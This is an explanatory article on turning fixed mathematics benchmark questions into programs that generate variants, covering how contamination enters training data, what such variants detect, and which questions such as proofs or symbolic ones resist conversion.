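# Turning Fixed Benchmark Questions into Parameterised Ones: How It Is Done, What It Detects and Which Questions It Cannot Cover

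## Memorised answers and questions with changeable parts

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Most mathematical benchmarks are static, meaning that their makers published the questions once, with fixed wording and answers. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which can easily include a published benchmark. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of benchmark questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model may give the right answer to a question it could not have solved.

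One response to the problem is to parameterise the question by replacing its fixed text with a small program that produces new versions, usually with different numbers, and computes the right answer to each. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for competition mathematics and called the new versions functional variants. If a model does much worse on the new versions than on the originals, memorised answers may explain the gap. How well they explain it depends on what the marking rewards, how the questions reached the training data, and what the model learned from them.

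### The question sets and their marking

Most of the evidence comes from five sources of questions. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 8,500 school word problems written by people for the dataset, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, in five levels of difficulty. Many researchers use a 500-question subset, MATH-500. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which supplied part of MATH, are school contests with short answers. High scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 000 to 999 as its answer (Mathematical Association of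 America [MAA], 2008). The Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has 12 questions worth 10 points each (CU Boulder, *Putnam exam*), and entrants must present all the necessary steps of a proof (MAA, *2025 Putnam Instructions for Supervisors*, 2025).

All of these sets except the Putnam suit automatic marking. The model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the stored one. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues put every final answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box. The program marks only what is in the box and ignores the rest of the working. It treats 0.5 as equal to 1/2, disregards spaces and units, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order.

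This shortcut is tolerable with human candidates, because people who reach the right answer have usually taken sensible steps. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the same does not hold for models. Their most telling example is a MATH question with a wrong reference answer. The equation √(3x+6) = x+2 has two solutions, −2 and 1, but the reference gives only 1. The researchers found models whose output matched the wrong reference answers to such questions, and the matches disappeared on corrected versions with new numbers. That looks like recall, although a solver who wrongly rejected −2 as spurious would also have answered 1.

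Scores on these sets have risen so much that a weak result from 2023 or 2024 is poor evidence about what a current model can work out. In 2021 the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH right. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers' November report on a family of open models, gives scores of 95.1% on GSM8K and 92.5% on that year's AIME for the largest model, and 92.3% and 88.2% for a model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

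### How questions reach the training data

The simplest way for a benchmark question to enter training data is as a verbatim copy. Many MATH problems were on a public contest website before they became a benchmark, and the MAA's *Putnam Archive* publishes recent problems with their solutions. *K2-Horizon* lists three sources of benchmark questions in training data: web pages that quote them, public datasets that include the test questions, and synthetic data built from benchmark problems. Its developers searched their corpus and removed 5,218 matches with the GSM8K test questions, in 966 documents, and 1,619 matches with MATH-500.

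Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured exposure question by question. He took a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem long enough to have one, and searched for it in the published training data of OLMo 2. He found 183 of the 346 stretches (52.9%). With 25-word stretches, which are very unlikely to match by chance, he found 77 of 219 (35.2%). Only 8.1% of the 15-word stretches and 6.8% of the 25-word ones turned up in the general web text, so most of the copies were in data collected for its mathematics, which is included to make models better at the subject.

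A copy need not be exact to inflate scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between the test item itself, a paraphrase of it, the source document without the question-and-answer framing, and later discussion of the benchmark. It notes that each inflates scores by a different mechanism and to a different degree. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions and "distilled" samples, meaning text that one model wrote and another model learned from.

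Test questions are hardest to trace when they enter a training set through text written by another model. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a training set of word problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as Python code, all written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Such a set can contain test questions that nobody copied, because the model that wrote the problems may have trained on the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that CodeAlpaca, a programming training set generated by GPT-3.5, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the questions in the benchmark HumanEval.

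### What a search for matching words misses

Developers mostly look for contamination by searching for runs of words or characters that test questions share with the training data. GPT-3's developers treated 13 consecutive words in common as contamination, and GPT-4's used 50 consecutive characters. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test question into overlapping 50-character strings, each starting one word after the last, and calculates the share that occur anywhere in the corpus. A question counts as clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more.

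Rewording a question defeats this check. One GSM8K problem begins with ducks that lay 16 eggs per day, three of which their owner eats for breakfast. In the version by Yang and colleagues, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and she "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The numbers and the answer are unchanged, but a search for ten matching words in a row finds nothing. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized open model of the time, on reworded copies of the test questions, and its score on the real GSM8K test rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. The result shows that a corpus can pass the usual check and still contain every test question in reworded form. It doesn't measure how much ordinary contamination raises scores, because this training was deliberate and concentrated on the test.

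Three years later the gap remains. *K2-Horizon* states that its search will not find a paraphrased or translated item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected training items that matched a test question in content but not in wording, then ran the filters from several model releases over them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these items. The test questions came from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, so the rate for school arithmetic might differ, though the filters process text the same way whatever the subject.

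The developers' report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a better filter, which shortlists similar pairs and has a second language model judge each one. On questions that the developers had deliberately altered, the judge caught 87.5% of the copies from one benchmark and 79.1% from another, with one false alarm. The filter still misses some copies, and only people who have the data can use it, which usually rules out outsiders.

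They can instead test the model, commonly by giving it the opening of a benchmark question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly. Anand ran this test on models that another developer had fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Math family and found that they recalled almost no more than unrelated models did. He suggests that such a model may keep the benefit of the leaked questions after losing the ability to recite them, but says his result is consistent with this and does not prove it.

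### The inference behind changed numbers

A parameterised question can test for memorisation without access to the training data and without getting the model to recite the original text. An invented example is *A baker fills 14 trays with 6 rolls each and burns 5 rolls; how many good rolls are left?* The answer is 14 × 6 − 5 = 79. If the numbers change to 23 trays, 8 rolls each and 9 burnt, the answer becomes 23 × 8 − 9 = 175. A model that can work out the first version should manage the second, because the steps are the same, but one that has only stored "79" alongside the text about the baker will give 79 or some other wrong number.

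Srivastava and colleagues base their test on the expectation that a model that solves the original question by reasoning should do equally well on the variants. They count a question as solved only if the model gets the original and several variants right, since it is unlikely to be lucky that often. Equal performance can be expected only if the new numbers make the question no harder. Giving a baker 4,871 trays, for example, would turn the question into a test of multiplication.

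The answer has to change, too. New wording around the old numbers, here called a renaming, is a less dependable test because a stored answer can survive it. Yang and colleagues' Llama model learned from reworded questions and got the originals right. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on known numbers of copies of the MATH test and found that the gain disappeared equally whether they changed the numbers or only the words, so what those models had stored depended on the exact text. The Llama model and the small models differed greatly in size and training, and nobody examining an unfamiliar model knows in advance which kind it resembles. A constant change, in which the numbers and therefore the answer differ, detects a stored answer in both cases.

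### Four things a model might have stored

So far "memorised" has meant that the model holds the answer. It may hold something more useful than that. One of the MATH questions that Srivastava and colleagues discuss has the reader find the value of *x* that makes *x*² − 14*x* + 3 as small as possible. The answer is 7, and training could have left a model with any of the following:

- the answer: this text goes with 7;
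- a formula: halve the number in front of *x* and drop the minus sign;
- a method: complete the square, which turns the expression into (*x* − 7)² − 46, and read off where the square is zero;
- a family of questions: hundreds of worked exercises about the lowest point of a quadratic, with all the usual twists.

Three changes to the question can tell these apart. The table gives the expected result for a model that had stored only what is named in the first column.

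| Stored | *x*² − 22*x* + 3 (answer 11) | 3*x*² − 12*x* + 5 (answer 2) | *x*² − 14*x* + 3, with *x* at least 10 (answer 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Formula | right | wrong | wrong |
| Method | right | right | wrong, unless the model adapts it |
| Family | right | right, if the exercises covered it | right, if the exercises covered it |

The first column of results shows the ordinary change of constants, which separates the stored answer from the other three but does not separate those three from each other. The second also changes only numbers, but one of them is a number that the formula treats as 1, so the result depends a good deal on which numbers the program's author chose to vary. The last column shows a structural change, after which the original procedure still gives 7 but 7 is no longer allowed.

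Stored families deserve the most attention, because developers now create them deliberately and in large numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues published a training set alongside MATH that included about 50,000 exercises from each of 100 hand-written scripts. *K2-Horizon* trained on about 250 million mathematics problems, over 80% of them from automatic generators. The training data for such a model may include thousands of questions that differ from a given variant only in their numbers. Cobbe and colleagues tried to prevent this effect in GSM8K by avoiding problems that share a template, so that a score on unseen questions would mean more, but turning a GSM8K problem into a program produces many problems with the same template.

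To measure how much a model gains from having memorised a family of questions, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Some runs used exact copies of the questions and others used rewritten ones. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had never trained on. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, so they call the effect shallow generalisation. The detective puzzles are weak evidence that the effect is shallow, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on them before the fine-tuning. The gain on unseen MuSR questions is solid, however, and searching the training data for copies of those questions would not have explained it.

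Whether a formula, a method or a family counts as contamination depends partly on what the score is for. The filter in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* treats "method leakage" as contamination alongside direct copies, though showing students a method is a normal part of teaching. If the score is meant to show whether a model has memorised the answers to GSM8K, changing the numbers is a direct test. Srivastava and colleagues go further, claiming that a model that does well across many variants must be deriving its answers step by step. The quadratic is a counterexample, because a model can answer it by halving 22, without any derivation.

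## How a fixed question is rewritten as a program

### The three functions

Srivastava and colleagues replace each MATH question with three short pieces of code, called functions. `inputs` draws the values that change from one version to the next, `problem` puts them into the question text, and `solution` computes the right answer from the same values. For the question about the baker, `inputs` would draw the numbers of trays, rolls and burnt rolls, `problem` would write out the story, and `solution` would multiply and subtract.

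Seven people did most of the conversion by hand. For each question, they had to decide which parts to vary and which values made sense together. They then had to write a solution function that matched the reasoning in the original worked answer. They also had to make the values vary enough, because a program that keeps drawing nearly the same numbers adds little to the original question.

### The SIXTEEN program

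One of the converted questions asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. The word has seven letters, two of them alike, so there are 7!/2! = 2,520 different arrangements (7! means 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Treating EE as a single letter leaves six letters to arrange, so the E's are together in 6! = 720 arrangements. The probability that they are together is 720/2,520 = 2/7, so the probability that they are apart is 5/7.

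The same argument works for a word of any length *n* with exactly two E's:

- together: (*n* − 1)! ÷ (*n*!/2) = 2/*n*
- apart: 1 − 2/*n* = (*n* − 2)/*n*

The `solution` function skips the counting. It takes the length of the word, forms the fraction (*n* − 2)/*n* and reduces it to lowest terms. A new instance comes about like this:

1. `inputs` draws a word length from 6 to 16, say 10.
2. It draws the number of letters that come before the E's, say 3.
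3. It fills the other eight places with random capital letters other than E, for example KRB before the E's and MTAKO after them. The word is KRBEEMTAKO.
4. `problem` puts KRBEEMTAKO where SIXTEEN stood in the question.
5. `solution` forms 8/10 and reduces it to 4/5.

Counting by hand gives the same answer. K and E each appear twice, so there are 10!/(2! × 2!) = 907,200 arrangements. The E's are together in 9!/2! = 181,440 of them, which is one fifth.

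The new version repeats K as well as E, whereas SIXTEEN repeats only E. A solver who counts arrangements therefore has to halve both totals, although this factor cancels out. The program draws each letter separately, so when there are eight letters other than E, at least two of them match about 71% of the time. This makes the new version slightly harder than the original for anyone who follows the published method, but no harder for someone who sees that only the positions of the E's matter.

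The program can also generate an instance with the same answer as the original question. Seven is one of the eleven possible word lengths, so if all lengths are equally likely, one instance in eleven has the answer 5/7. Among three instances, the chance that at least one has this answer is about 25%, but the chance that all three do is less than one in a thousand. A model that has only memorised the original answer is therefore unlikely to pass if it must solve every instance. GPT-4 solved the original question and one of its three new versions, but this success is weak evidence that it could do the calculation, since the word in that version may have had seven letters.

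### Conditions that the question leaves unstated

The `inputs` function never draws an extra E, because a third one would make the formula wrong. Many questions depend on conditions like this, which nobody wrote down because the original numbers happened to satisfy them.

The second program that Srivastava and colleagues print is based on a question about two spinners. In the original question, one spinner has sections numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other has sections numbered 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The solver has to find the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. The answer is 7/20. Every number on the second spinner is odd, so the product is even only when the first spinner shows an even number. The `solution` function therefore checks only the first spinner's number for evenness, which is correct only because `inputs` always draws odd numbers for the second.

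The program gets another condition wrong. It can add up to five extra numbers to the first spinner, but the question text still gives that spinner "four equal sections", so a version with seven numbers contradicts itself. GPT-4 had instructions to reply NO SOLUTION if it did not know an answer, and it did so for all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that its correct answer to the original was spurious. However, NO SOLUTION was a reasonable reply to any version with extra numbers, and five out of six versions should have them if every count from zero to five is equally likely.

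The spinner program also changes how much arithmetic the question needs. The original products are all below 50, while those in the new versions can have ten digits. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their generators can produce numbers too large for a fair test of reasoning, but say this is rare.

### Seeds and snapshots

A computer normally produces "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the value that starts the formula. The same seed always gives the same draws. Srivastava and colleagues build each seed by converting the name of a month, such as "Dec-2023", and the text of the original question and answer into numbers. Each question then has its own draws every month, and anyone with the code can reproduce them.

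Running all the programs with one month's seeds produces a snapshot, which contains one instance of every converted question. It has the same format as MATH, so researchers can use it with the existing marking software. But a snapshot is still a fixed set of questions, and once public it can enter training data as easily as MATH did. Srivastava and colleagues therefore promised to release three new snapshots every quarter, starting with October, November and December 2023.

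They decided never to release the programs. Developers could use them to generate unlimited training questions of exactly the kind in the test, and a good score would then show only that the model had practised. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys properly. They can look for mistakes in the published instances, but the fault in the spinner program is visible mainly because the paper prints the code.

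### Names and numbers in school problems

School word problems are easier to convert, since most are short stories with a few numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made templates from 100 questions picked at random from the GSM8K test set. The slots in each template hold numbers as well as words such as people's names, foods and currencies. Each slot has its own set of allowed values, and conditions restrict which numbers can appear together. Often one number must divide another so that the answer is a whole number.

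One benchmark question is about a phone booth that charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes of a call and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A template for this question could use *p* and *q* for the two prices, *m* for the minute at which the price changes and *t* for the length of the call. The answer key would be *mp* + (*t* − *m*)*q*, which is correct only if the call lasts at least *m* minutes. For an 8-minute call it gives $5.00, although the caller owes $4.80. The question also describes the second price as a drop, so *q* must be lower than *p*.

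To catch such mistakes, Mirzadeh and colleagues used software to confirm that the original values no longer appeared in the template, met its conditions and produced the original answer. People also read ten random instances of each template. After testing all the models, the researchers rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This last check takes little extra work and can find a wrong answer key, but it will miss one that two models happen to match.

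The new questions are meant to test reasoning more than arithmetic, so their numbers are close to those in GSM8K. The numbers could not be quite as small, because each template needed 50 instances and the conditions rule out many combinations. As a result, more of the answers have three digits and fewer have one or two. Two of the models were also given sums without a story to check whether this mattered. They added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so the slightly larger numbers alone probably explain little of any fall in score.

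The 100 templates, with 50 instances each, make 5,000 questions, arranged as 50 snapshots. Mirzadeh and colleagues also produced versions that changed only the names and others that changed only the numbers, so the two kinds of change can be compared on the same questions. Unlike Srivastava and colleagues, they published their templates.

They then changed the structure of some templates. In one version of the phone question, the price falls again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, and a 60-minute call costs $24. Another version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which lowers the cost to $18. The formula for two prices gives $31, which is wrong for both versions. A separate set of templates adds an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. The remark changes neither the method nor the answer, but a model may include it in the calculation.

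### Answer keys worked out as formulas

Competition problems are harder to convert, because changing one number can make the problem impossible. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, converted questions from the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They first studied how the numbers in a question determine its answer. They then replaced some of those numbers with variables and specified the values each could take, called its feasible set. They left special constants such as π unchanged. Finally, they derived the answer by hand as an expression in the variables and set how it should be rounded.

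One AIME problem shows why the numbers cannot all vary freely. Six points A, B, C, D, E and F lie on a line in that order, and a seventh point G lies off the line. AF is 73, AC is 26, DF is 33, BD is 22 and CE is 31. G is 40 from C and 30 from D, and the solver must find the area of triangle BGE. CD is 73 − 26 − 33 = 14. Triangle CDG therefore has sides of 14, 30 and 40, so G is 24 above the line. BE is 22 − 14 + 31 = 39, so the area is ½ × 39 × 24 = 468.

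Changing AF alone to 120 would make CD 61, which is impossible because CD is part of BD and BD is 22. Yao and colleagues instead use one variable, *x*, which is any whole number from 4 to 12. They set AC to *x* + 18, BD to *x* + 14 and AF to *x* + 65, and leave the other distances unchanged. CD is then always 14 and the height of G is always 24. Only the base BE changes, to *x* + 31, so the answer is 12(*x* + 31). The original problem is the case *x* = 8, and *x* = 5 gives 432.

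Some of Yao and colleagues' answer keys are correct only because of the values in the feasible set. One question asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, where 5 can be replaced by 3, 7, 11 or 13. There are 44 positive squares below 2023, and the key divides 44 by the chosen divisor and rounds down, which gives 8 for the original question. This works for all five allowed values because they are prime. For 4 the key would give 11, but the right answer is 22, since the square of every even number is divisible by 4. The stored record lists the allowed values without the reason for them, so someone who later added a value could easily break the key.

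In another case the question text and the key do not match. An AIME problem describes a lottery in which Jen picks four numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}, and the answer is 116. The template replaces only the 10, with a number from 10 to 20. If that number is 15, the set becomes {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 15}, which most readers would take to have ten members. On that reading the answer is still 116. The key, 376, is right only if the set contains every whole number from 1 to 15.

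The answer can also stay the same by design. Three of the eleven example templates that Yao and colleagues print have a fixed number as the answer key. In one, a frog makes random jumps along a number line, and the question asks for the probability that it ever lands on 10. The probability is ½ whichever positive whole number replaces 10, so the requested sum of numerator and denominator is always 3. A model that has memorised "3" for this question passes every variant, so even a strict score does not detect the memorisation.

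Even when the answer varies, a variant may be identical to the original question, because the feasible set includes the original numbers in all eleven examples. Yao and colleagues use up to five variants of each problem. If a feasible set has only five values, five different variants must include the original.

### Putnam problems with a single answer

Many Putnam problems have no short final answer for a program to check. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collected 522 problems from the competitions between 1938 and 2023, and added a simple final step to 221 of them to produce such an answer. One problem from 2016 asks which positive integers have a certain property, and the answer is 1 and every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The modified problem asks for the sum of the first *k* such integers, which is 2*k*² − 4*k* + 3. For *k* = 3 this gives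 9, the sum of 1, 2 and 6.

The final step gives the problem an answer that can be marked, but a solver could find that answer without a proof by testing small values of *n*, noticing the pattern 1, 2, 6, 10 and adding up the terms. Gulati and colleagues read answers by OpenAI's o1-preview and found that it often reached the right result through claims it had not justified.

Python scripts produce variations of 100 of the problems. Some scripts change only the names of variables, which leaves the answer unchanged, and others change constants too. The wording also changes. One problem from 2011 asks how many points in a grid whose coordinates both run from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a "growing spiral". In the new version, the coordinates run from 0 to 4680, *x* and *y* become *w* and *v*, and the points are labelled L instead of P. In the published solution, the count for a grid that runs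 from 0 to *N* is (*N* + 1) + *N* + *N* + (*N* − 1) + (*N* − 2), or 5*N* − 2, so the answer changes from 10,053 to 23,398.

Only 37 of the 100 variations change constants. The other 63 keep the original answer, so most of the set is a less dependable test for stored answers than the spiral example suggests. Gulati and colleagues expect evaluators to run the scripts themselves. Anyone can generate new questions this way, including developers who want them for training.

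### Renaming and rewriting by a language model

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, made a larger collection called PutnamGAP by giving the work to a language model, OpenAI's o3. It has 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024, each with four renamed versions and one version with new numbers. The renamed versions replace the variables as follows:

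- **Descriptive:** a meaningful phrase, such as `populationDensity`.
- **Confusing:** a string of unrelated words, such as `walnutVioletTerrace`.
- **Misleading:** a mathematical term for something else, such as `primeFieldOrder` for an ordinary real number.
- **Garbled:** random characters, such as `xcQ7h2ZfRw9v`.

Constants such as π keep their names, and software rejects any new name that the problem already uses. Comparing the four could help show whether a model relies on familiar symbols, does worse with long names or follows a false hint.

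The version with new numbers takes four stages:

1. o3 reads the problem and its solution and lists the details that could change without altering the main steps.
2. It receives new values for those details and writes a new solution with the same steps in the same order.
3. The new values go from the finished solution back into the question.
4. Five separate runs of o3 judge the result, and all five must accept it. If any of them rejects it, o3 repairs the problem and the judges try again, for up to 15 rounds.

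A version is accepted after two clean rounds in a row according to one part of the paper, and three according to another. People then check a sample of the accepted versions. About three quarters of the problems ask for proofs, so a language model marks these against a full reference solution.

The example Hao and colleagues print in full shows the weaknesses of both kinds of change. The problem, from 1938, describes a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height, and asks which shape has the greatest volume for a given surface area. The question names no variables, so all four renamed versions repeat it word for word, and only the reference solution has new names.

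The version with new numbers also changes the object, which now has a single cone half as high as the cylinder and a flat bottom that counts towards the surface. The main steps are the same: writing down the surface and the volume, eliminating one unknown, differentiating and checking the end points. In the original, they give a height of 2/√5 times the radius, or about 0.894. The new version requires solving a cubic equation for this ratio, 15*k*³ − 32*k*² + 96*k* − 128 = 0, which gives *k* ≈ 1.552. That answer is correct, but the algebra is harder, so a model could fail the new version even if it solved the original without recalling a memorised answer.

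### The designs compared

The table treats renaming and changed numbers separately where a design has both. It leaves out the structural changes to the school problems.

| Design | What changes | What stays | Who writes the answer key | Does the original answer survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Numbers, words or labels, chosen for each question | The rest of the wording and the intended method | A person, as code | Sometimes by chance, as with a seven-letter word |
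| Mirzadeh and colleagues, names only | Names of people, foods, currencies and so on | Numbers and method | A person, as part of the template | Yes |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, numbers | Numbers that meet the template's conditions | Story and method | A person, as part of the template | Usually not |
| Yao and colleagues | Selected numbers | Most of the wording, and constants such as π | A person, as a formula, a list or a fixed number | Yes, if the key is a fixed number or the original values come up |
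| Gulati and colleagues, renaming | Variable names and wording | Constants and method | A person, from the published solution | Yes |
| Gulati and colleagues, constants | Constants, variable names and wording | The intended method | A person, as a script based on the published solution | Usually not |
| Hao and colleagues, renaming | Variable names, if the question has any | Everything else | The competition's own solution, with new names | Yes |
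| Hao and colleagues, new numbers | Numbers, and sometimes the object in the problem | The order of the main steps | o3, with other runs of o3 as judges | Usually not |

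## Which questions cannot be parameterised

Some questions contain nothing that a program can usefully change. Researchers' counts of the questions they could not convert are the best evidence of how widely the method applies. These questions also affect the scores, because an evaluator has to decide how to treat a question that has no variants. In the published results for MATH, a model passed such a question by answering the original correctly.

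### Questions that are already general

Srivastava and colleagues labelled a MATH question static if they could not generalise it. The two extremes they describe are questions already in symbolic form and questions that permit only one formulation.

*Simplify (x + y)² − (x − y)²* is an invented example of a question in symbolic form. The answer is 4*xy*. Changing the letters would only rename the answer. Replacing them with numbers would give questions such as (17 + 6)² − (17 − 6)², which is 408, but anyone can work that out by arithmetic without the algebra that the original tests. Adding coefficients is better, because the solver still needs the algebra to simplify (3*x* + 5*y*)² − (3*x* − 5*y*)² to 60*xy*. Whether a question is already as general as possible therefore depends partly on how much the program's author is willing to add.

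The 2016 Putnam problem to which Gulati and colleagues added a sum is harder to parameterise usefully, because its answer is already a formula, 2*k*² − 4*k* + 3. A program could set *k* to 10 (giving 163) or 25 (giving 1,153) and so produce any number of different answers, but a model that had memorised the published formula would get every version right.

### Questions with only one formulation

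The question *How many convex regular polyhedra are there?* has one answer, five, and contains no number to replace. An author could ask about four dimensions instead, where the answer is six, but the solver would need a different and much harder argument.

Other questions contain numbers that they cannot do without. Gulati and colleagues call these problem-specific constants and give them as one reason for leaving Putnam problems out of their variations. A MATH question about Euler shows the difficulty, although Srivastava and colleagues did convert it. It says that Euler discovered that *n*² − *n* + 41 gives prime numbers for many small values of *n*, and asks for the smallest positive *n* at which the values for *n* and *n* + 1 share a factor greater than 1. The solution takes three steps:

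1. The two values differ by 2*n*, so any prime factor they share must divide 2*n*.
2. Both values are odd, so that prime must divide *n* itself.
3. It then divides *n*² − *n* as well, and so must divide 41. The smallest possible *n* is 41.

The argument also works for 43, and gives 43. But the remark about primes is no longer true, because the values begin 43, 45, 49, 55 and 63, and only the first is prime. For 45 the answer is 3, the smallest prime that divides 45. For 44 all the values are even and the answer is 1. An author can keep the remark only by choosing from the few numbers that behave like 41, such as 11 and 17. The answer is then always the number printed in the question, which a model could copy.

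Gulati and colleagues also left out problems whose solutions do not generalise. An invented example is the problem of finding the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. A short search by hand finds the answer, 1,729. If "two different ways" becomes "three different ways", the answer is 87,539,319, which is impractical to find by hand.

When no simple formula gives the answer, an author can sometimes store a list of answers instead. Yao and colleagues do this for an AMC question about a function *f* on the positive integers. For every *n*, the sum of *d* × *f*(*n*/*d*) over all divisors *d* of *n* is 1. The original question asks for *f*(2023), and the template allows 2019, 2021, 2023, 2027 and 2029 and stores the answer for each.

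The five versions are not equally hard. Taking *n* = 1 shows that *f*(1) = 1. A prime *p* has only the divisors 1 and *p*, so *f*(*p*) + *p* = 1 and *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. Both 2027 and 2029 are prime, so this formula gives their answers directly, −2026 and −2028. The original number is 7 × 17², so its solver must also work out how *f* behaves on a product before reaching (1 − 7) × (1 − 17) = 96.

### Proofs

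Gulati and colleagues also leave problems out because some have no constants and some have no answer that a program can mark. Both reasons often apply to proof problems, which usually state the result and ask the solver to prove it.

Even when a proof problem contains a number, changing it can make the statement false. In the invented problem *Prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n*, replacing 6 with 7 makes the statement false, since 2³ − 2 is 6. Replacing 6 with 2 or 3 keeps it true but makes the problem easier. A new version of similar difficulty needs another true statement, such as that *n*⁵ − *n* is always divisible by 30, which the published proof does not cover. The program's author therefore needs a new theorem, whereas a question with a numerical answer requires a formula that works for new inputs.

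Gulati and colleagues add a final step that makes some of these problems usable, but they excluded any problem they could not modify this way. They kept 522 of the roughly 1,040 competition problems from the years they cover, so about half were left out before anyone wrote a script to vary them.

Many Putnam problems ask for a definite answer and a proof that it is right, so they can be classed as either calculations or proofs. Hao and colleagues, whose collection includes one more year, count only 248 of its 1,051 problems as calculations and the other 803 as proofs.

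### What the counts measure

| Question set | Questions | Converted | Which questions the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 2,060 (41.2%) | Those that at least one of 13 models had solved |
| Putnam, Gulati and colleagues | 522 | 100 (19.2%), of which 37 have new constants | A selection that covers many subjects and was feasible to vary |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 37 (92.5%) | All |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 24 (80.0%) | All |
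| AIME 2025 | 30 | 25 (83.3%) | All |
| Putnam, Hao and colleagues | 1,051 | 1,051 (100%) | All |

Nobody had yet tried to convert the remaining 2,940 MATH questions, so the first row does not show that this 58.8% cannot be converted. Srivastava and colleagues had no need to convert questions that every model had failed, because a model earns no credit for a question whose original it got wrong.

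The 2,060 questions also seem to include some that have no real variants. They are supposed to cover everything the models solved, and GPT-4 alone solved 239 questions that Srivastava and colleagues could not generalise. That leaves at most 1,821 with versions that differ from the original.

GPT-4's results give a better estimate of how many MATH questions can be converted. GPT-4 solved 1,299 original questions, and 1,060 of these (81.6%) had real variants. The rate for the AMC and AIME sets together is similar, at 86 out of 100. Neither figure necessarily applies to the MATH questions that no model solved, which are probably harder on average.

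The conversion also goes out of date as models improve, because its questions were chosen by what existing models could solve. If a later model solved 4,500 of the 5,000 originals, at least 2,440 of its correct answers would be to unconverted questions. Srivastava and colleagues planned to cover the rest of MATH in their next release.

The Putnam figure of 19.2% does not measure the share of problems that can be converted either, since Gulati and colleagues converted only a selection and describe wider coverage as future work. Of the 100 variations, 63 keep the original answer, so a model that had memorised all 100 original answers and recognised the problems under their new names would still score at least 63%.

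### How Hao and colleagues reached 100%

Hao and colleagues could convert every Putnam problem because their requirement for a variant is looser: only the main steps of the solution have to stay the same. Even the statement to be proved may change, so they can vary proofs and questions without constants.

They illustrate the method with the inequality *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*), for positive numbers. The proof expands (√*a* − √*b*)² ≥ 0 and moves one term to the other side. The new statement is *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2√(*ab* + *ac*), and the same steps prove it, starting from (√*a* − √(*b* + *c*))² ≥ 0. The original is already in symbolic form, so it might well have counted as static by the standard that Srivastava and colleagues applied. The new version only replaces *b* with *b* + *c*, so a model that has memorised the original theorem could prove it by making that substitution.

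A wider definition of a variant makes it harder to keep the difficulty constant. Hao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare each original with its rewritten version. The model was given both solutions but was not told which problem was the original. It rated 537 pairs equally difficult, 487 of the new versions harder and 27 easier. Excluding the harder versions reduces coverage from 100% to 53.7%. These ratings come from only one model, and Hao and colleagues do not treat them as a full measure of difficulty. But the judges in their repair procedure eventually accepted a version of every problem, so the 100% figure does not show how many Putnam problems have a fair variant.

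Results on proofs are also less stable than results on calculations. Hao and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in their original form and counted how often it failed when only the names changed. Averaged across 18 models and four kinds of renaming, the failure rate was 40.3% for proofs and 24.4% for calculations. Renaming leaves the mathematics unchanged, and each model had one attempt at each version, so some of these failures are probably due to chance. If a model fails a proof problem only after its content changes, that is therefore weak evidence that the model had memorised the original proof.

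### The 239 questions that GPT-4 could not fail

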